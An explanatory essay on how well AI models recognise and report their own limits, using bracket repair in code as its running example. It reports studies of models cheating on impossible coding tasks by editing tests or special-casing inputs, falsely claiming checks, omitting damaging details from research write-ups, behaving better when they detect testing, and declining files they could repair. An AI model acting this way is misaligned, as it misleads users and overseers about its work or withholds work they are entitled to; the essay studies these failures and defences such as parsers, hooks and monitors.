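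The addition example shows only that Claude misdescribed its method on a sum it got right. A model with no information about how it adds could still correctly predict that it will succeed on two-digit sums and fail on twenty-digit ones.

### When a general belief gives the right warning

The programmer with the broken file needs a correct warning, whether the model got it from self-knowledge or from a forum. General beliefs can be quite accurate. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the average measured accuracy of other models predicted, with a correlation of 0.83, which subjects would be hard for a model. If models also share weaknesses on brackets, the belief that long and deeply nested files cause errors would help a model decide which files to decline.

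When nobody can measure a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking it about AI agents in general rather than about itself, which gives predictions that are about as accurate and less flattering. The programmer might learn more by asking how reliably AI models repair 2,000-line files than by asking the model about its own reliability.

GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL performed very differently on Rai and colleagues' prompts with three closing parentheses, so a single warning based on a general belief about language models, or even about GPT-2, could not have been correct for both.

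A model's beliefs about itself also go out of date, because its training text mostly describes earlier models. A newer model that had seen only complaints about miscounted parentheses, like the one in the ClojureVerse thread, might decline files it could repair. Suppose it declines every file with more than 100 brackets but is reliable up to 400. If 40 of 100 files have fewer than 100 brackets and another 40 have between 100 and 400, the outdated belief cuts coverage from 80% to 40% without preventing any errors in the second group.

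Training a model on its own measured behaviour doesn't fully solve this. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models this way. The models got better at the particular kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

A model's warning that it may miscount brackets can be wrong if the model has a parser, because the belief that language models miscount brackets is about models working alone. A coding agent with a parser can check a file of any ordinary length. If it repeats the belief and declines to fix the file, the programmer loses a repair that the agent could have tested. A model can also make the opposite mistake if it has learned that coding agents can run parsers but is working in a chat without one. The prompt normally lists the available tools, so a model can correct this particular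 error by reading the list.

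## Reporting a limit or inventing a fix

A coding agent with a parser can still fail to run it, or falsely claim that it did. Recognising a limit and reporting it are separate abilities. Most of the evidence on reporting comes from tests that give a model a task it can't properly complete and record what it does next.

### What programmers say about bracket repair

The evidence on how coding agents repair brackets comes from programmers' accounts, which give no error rates and often don't name the model. In May 2026, code_witch (2026), a programmer on a Clojure chat forum, described asking a coding assistant for help with a deeply nested file. The assistant wrote a believable file with broken brackets deep inside. They fixed it, and the next change broke it again. One reply recommended a repair program because it saves the tokens that models use looping over unbalanced parentheses. Another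 advised running a check automatically after every edit, so that tools handle the problem instead of the agent.

The skills.sh page that forbids repair by hand takes the same position. Contrary reports also come from 2026. The programmer in the ClojureVerse thread who almost never had trouble with Claude Opus 4.6 was using a standard coding agent with no added tools. Both kinds of report may be accurate, since they concern different models and code.

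Agents may loop because a parser detects a missing bracket without showing where it belongs. The line `(+ 1 (* 2 3 4)` lacks one closing parenthesis. Adding it at the end gives `(+ 1 (* 2 3 4))`, which equals 25, while adding it after the 3 gives `(+ 1 (* 2 3) 4)`, which equals 11. Clojure accepts both. In a long file, the parser may report only that the text ended before an expression was closed, hundreds of lines after the mistake. A contributor to *#_ as a semantic block-closing marker for LLM-friendly Clojure* recommends a tool that places parentheses according to the indentation, which models usually get right. If the 4 is on its own line directly below the 1, it probably belongs to the addition.

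### Puzzles that take too many moves

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from early 2025 on puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of n disks between pegs, one disk at a time, takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but from about that size they wrote less, although most of their 64,000-token budget was left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Petty and colleagues found a similar drop in effort on long grammar problems.

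Critics objected that some of the puzzles need more output than the models could write. At ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. A model that stopped and explained this would have behaved sensibly, but the grading counted only a complete list of legal moves. The limit doesn't explain why the models began to fail at 8 disks, because that solution's 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. Accumulated mistakes might explain those failures. If a model had an independent 0.5% chance of error on each move, it would finish 31 moves correctly 86% of the time, 255 moves 28% of the time and 1,023 moves 0.6% of the time.

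Critics also objected that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a three-person boat, so a model that correctly replied "this is impossible" would score zero. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model's training text contained few examples of the puzzle.

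The objections weaken the claim that reasoning collapses at a fixed level of complexity, and they show that a test can penalise the report a user would want. They do not explain why models write less at sizes where a full solution would have fitted.

### Coding tasks that cannot be done honestly

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two standard coding benchmarks and altered the tests, the short programs that check whether code gives the right output, to conflict with the instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. They told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so a model could pass only by cheating.

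On tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the exact test input or returned an object that counted as equal to any value.

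Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions. The table shows how each change affected cheating and performance on the original, solvable tasks.

| Change | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model flag the task for a person and stop | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | slightly worse |
| Tell the model to stop and explain flawed tests (short problems) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | no significant change |
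| Hide the tests | fell to nearly zero | worse |
| Make the tests read-only | stopped edits to the tests but not other methods | about the same |
| Allow one submission instead of several | average fell from 38% to 33% | fell from 83% to 80% |

GPT-5 usually cheated on impossible tasks, but it cheated much less when it had the option to flag them. The option barely reduced its performance on solvable tasks, so the model could often tell which tasks were impossible. A model can spot a contradictory test by reading it, but a long file of brackets contains no such contradiction. These results therefore show how willing models are to report a problem, but not whether they can recognise when a task exceeds what they can do reliably.

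Developers now publish similar tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates:

| Model | Impossible coding, no warning | Impossible coding, told not to cheat | Impossible computer use, no warning | Impossible computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
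| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could pass this test and still give a false account of its work.

Behaviour in daily use may be worse than in these tests. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of a later Anthropic card, the company examined 886 sessions of its staff's work with Claude Mythos 5. It found that the model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

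Newer models also respond to signs that someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post reporting a few days' work, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs across a set of tempting tasks, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34% to 7%. In some runs the model also described its solution falsely, giving numbers that didn't match its code. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Low cheating rates in tests may therefore overstate how honestly a model reports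 its limits in ordinary work.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should have abstained from answering. Some questions rested on false premises or had no known answer. Others left out essential facts, such as a question about a dog's drug dose that didn't give the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

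Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, even on mathematics and science. They often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made them worse at abstaining. A carefully written prompt helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt it fixes the underlying problem.

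The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025. Another language model judged their answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The questions also differ from bracket checking, where a long string has a definite answer. The results matter here mainly because they show that training a model to solve more problems can make it less likely to say when it can't solve one.

### Research write-ups that leave things out

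An invented fix can also be a misleading report made of true statements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

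Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also presented largely existing methods as new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but researchers had to check every result. An agent could mislead a programmer in the same way by accurately listing the brackets it changed without mentioning that the file still fails to parse.

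### Why models guess and claim success

One cause is that most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found this rule in nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers who optimise models for such scores therefore encourage guessing.

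Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 60%, a mistake costs 1.5 points. In the earlier example, a model correctly judged 48 of 50 short files and 22 of 50 long ones. The new rule reverses which policy scores higher:

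| Policy | Right | Wrong | Usual score | Score with a 60% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every file | 70 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
| Answer only the short files | 48 | 2 | 48 | 45 |

Kalai and colleagues also connect wrong answers to expressivity. They prove that when a model must choose between two answers, its error rate is at least as high as the lowest rate any model of its kind could reach in judging whether an answer is right. If no model of that kind can represent the task, some errors are unavoidable. The bound does not apply if the model may abstain. They point out that a system that answers from a fixed list or a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates.

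Their letter-counting example resembles the bracket problem. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials, it guessed 2 or 3 instead of declining to answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text, spelled out the word and counted one.

Training can also reward the appearance of success. Mohsin and colleagues note that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that the reward models used in training learn this preference. A reward for passing coding tests is the same whether the model fixes the fault or writes code that detects the test. Kirichenko and colleagues examined one model at successive stages of training and found that the stage with automatically checked rewards made it abstain less often.

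Models are also poor at finding mistakes without outside feedback. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in competition solutions by three leading models of the time, then asked 29 models to judge the same steps. The weaker ones accepted nearly everything. Judging from the scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44%. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 87% across right and wrong steps. Checking a bracket is much simpler than checking a proof, but a model that tends to approve whatever it reads could also overlook a wrong bracket in its own repair.

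### One false report, three possible faults

Suppose an agent repairs a 2,000-line file, leaves one bracket wrong and reports that the file is fixed. The remedy depends on what went wrong inside the agent.

The agent may have had no internal signal of the error. This is likely when a model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-2 XL did on lines that needed three closing parentheses. Rewarding such a model for abstaining would not help it identify its bad repairs, because nothing inside it varies with its chance of being right. It needs an external check or a record of where it has failed before.

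Alternatively, the agent may have had a signal and not acted on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but still fail to abstain. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) looked for such signals in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using real questions from an internet forum, some of which rested on a false premise. The models' confidence barely separated the faulty questions from the sound ones, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, while simple classifiers that read the models' internal states reached 0.69 to 0.73. Rewards for abstaining, or a separate program that reads the internal state, could use that information, but a user can't get it from the tone of the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, and such expressions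 separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

The agent may also have falsely claimed to have checked the file. Better calibration would not prevent this, because the agent may know that it ran no parser. The programmer needs a record that the agent can't alter, such as a log of each command and its result, to look for the parser's output instead of relying on the agent's summary.

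### Declining because of the prompt

Abstention isn't always a sign of self-knowledge. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect. One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

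When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had previously skipped. Every question had a definite answer, but the reason given for at least 94.6% of the abstentions was that the question was impossible to answer.

The questions the models declined were, however, harder than average. Without the extra option, the models scored 66% on those questions and about 79% on all the questions. A model that could work out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time, would also score about 66%. If the models were meant to answer only when they were at least 70% confident, many of these abstentions would have been reasonable. Their mistake was to give the question, rather than their own uncertainty, as the reason for abstaining.

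The effect was stronger on harder problems, weaker in larger models, and hardly appeared on four-option questions about science and medicine. Bracket checking is a yes-or-no task that can take many steps, so it resembles the questions that were most affected. A developer who adds "cannot tell" to a bracket test should also run the test without it, and compare the model's accuracy on the strings it had answered "cannot tell" with its accuracy on the rest.

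### Comparing the remedies

A single benchmark can easily give credit for abstention, but developers' incentives will change only if the influential benchmarks do so. The case for Kalai and colleagues' version is mainly mathematical, whereas Zhong and colleagues' option to flag a task has experimental support. Either can help only a model whose confidence varies with its accuracy. Training on a score that credits abstention could also teach a model to use the wording of abstention indiscriminately, which Ling and colleagues suspect has already happened. Cautious abstention also reduces coverage, as the theoretical results on bracket depth and parity showed. Better signals can make that loss smaller. Wagner's method, which uses separate cut-offs for unanswerable questions and probable mistakes, kept 75% of the correct answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 31% for a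 single confidence cut-off.

Stating the tested range requires no self-knowledge from the model. For example, a developer could publish that a model without tools correctly judged at least 95% of bracket strings up to 200 symbols and depth 6. The agent or the software around it can measure a file's length and depth and warn when the file falls outside that range. The developer has to repeat the tests for every new version, and the figures may not hold for code unlike the test files. A model trained to assess itself could also judge whether it can handle a particular file, but that training needs measured results too.

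For brackets, a parser is better than either. It takes a fraction of a second, works at any ordinary length and gives the same answer every time. Telling the agent to run it may not be enough, because Mythos 5 skipped checks that took almost no effort. A hook, a program that the surrounding software runs after every edit, can run the parser without leaving the choice to the agent.

A parser checks only that the brackets match, so even an empty file passes. If a repair should change only brackets, a second program can delete all the brackets from the old and new versions and check that the remaining text is identical. This would catch an agent that removed the troublesome code, but not a bracket in the wrong place, such as the one that turns 25 into 11. Finding a misplaced bracket takes tests of what the code does that the agent can't edit, or a programmer who knows what the code is for.

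Where no such program exists, a second language model can review the work, but less reliably. Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software repairs. Each review also requires another model run.
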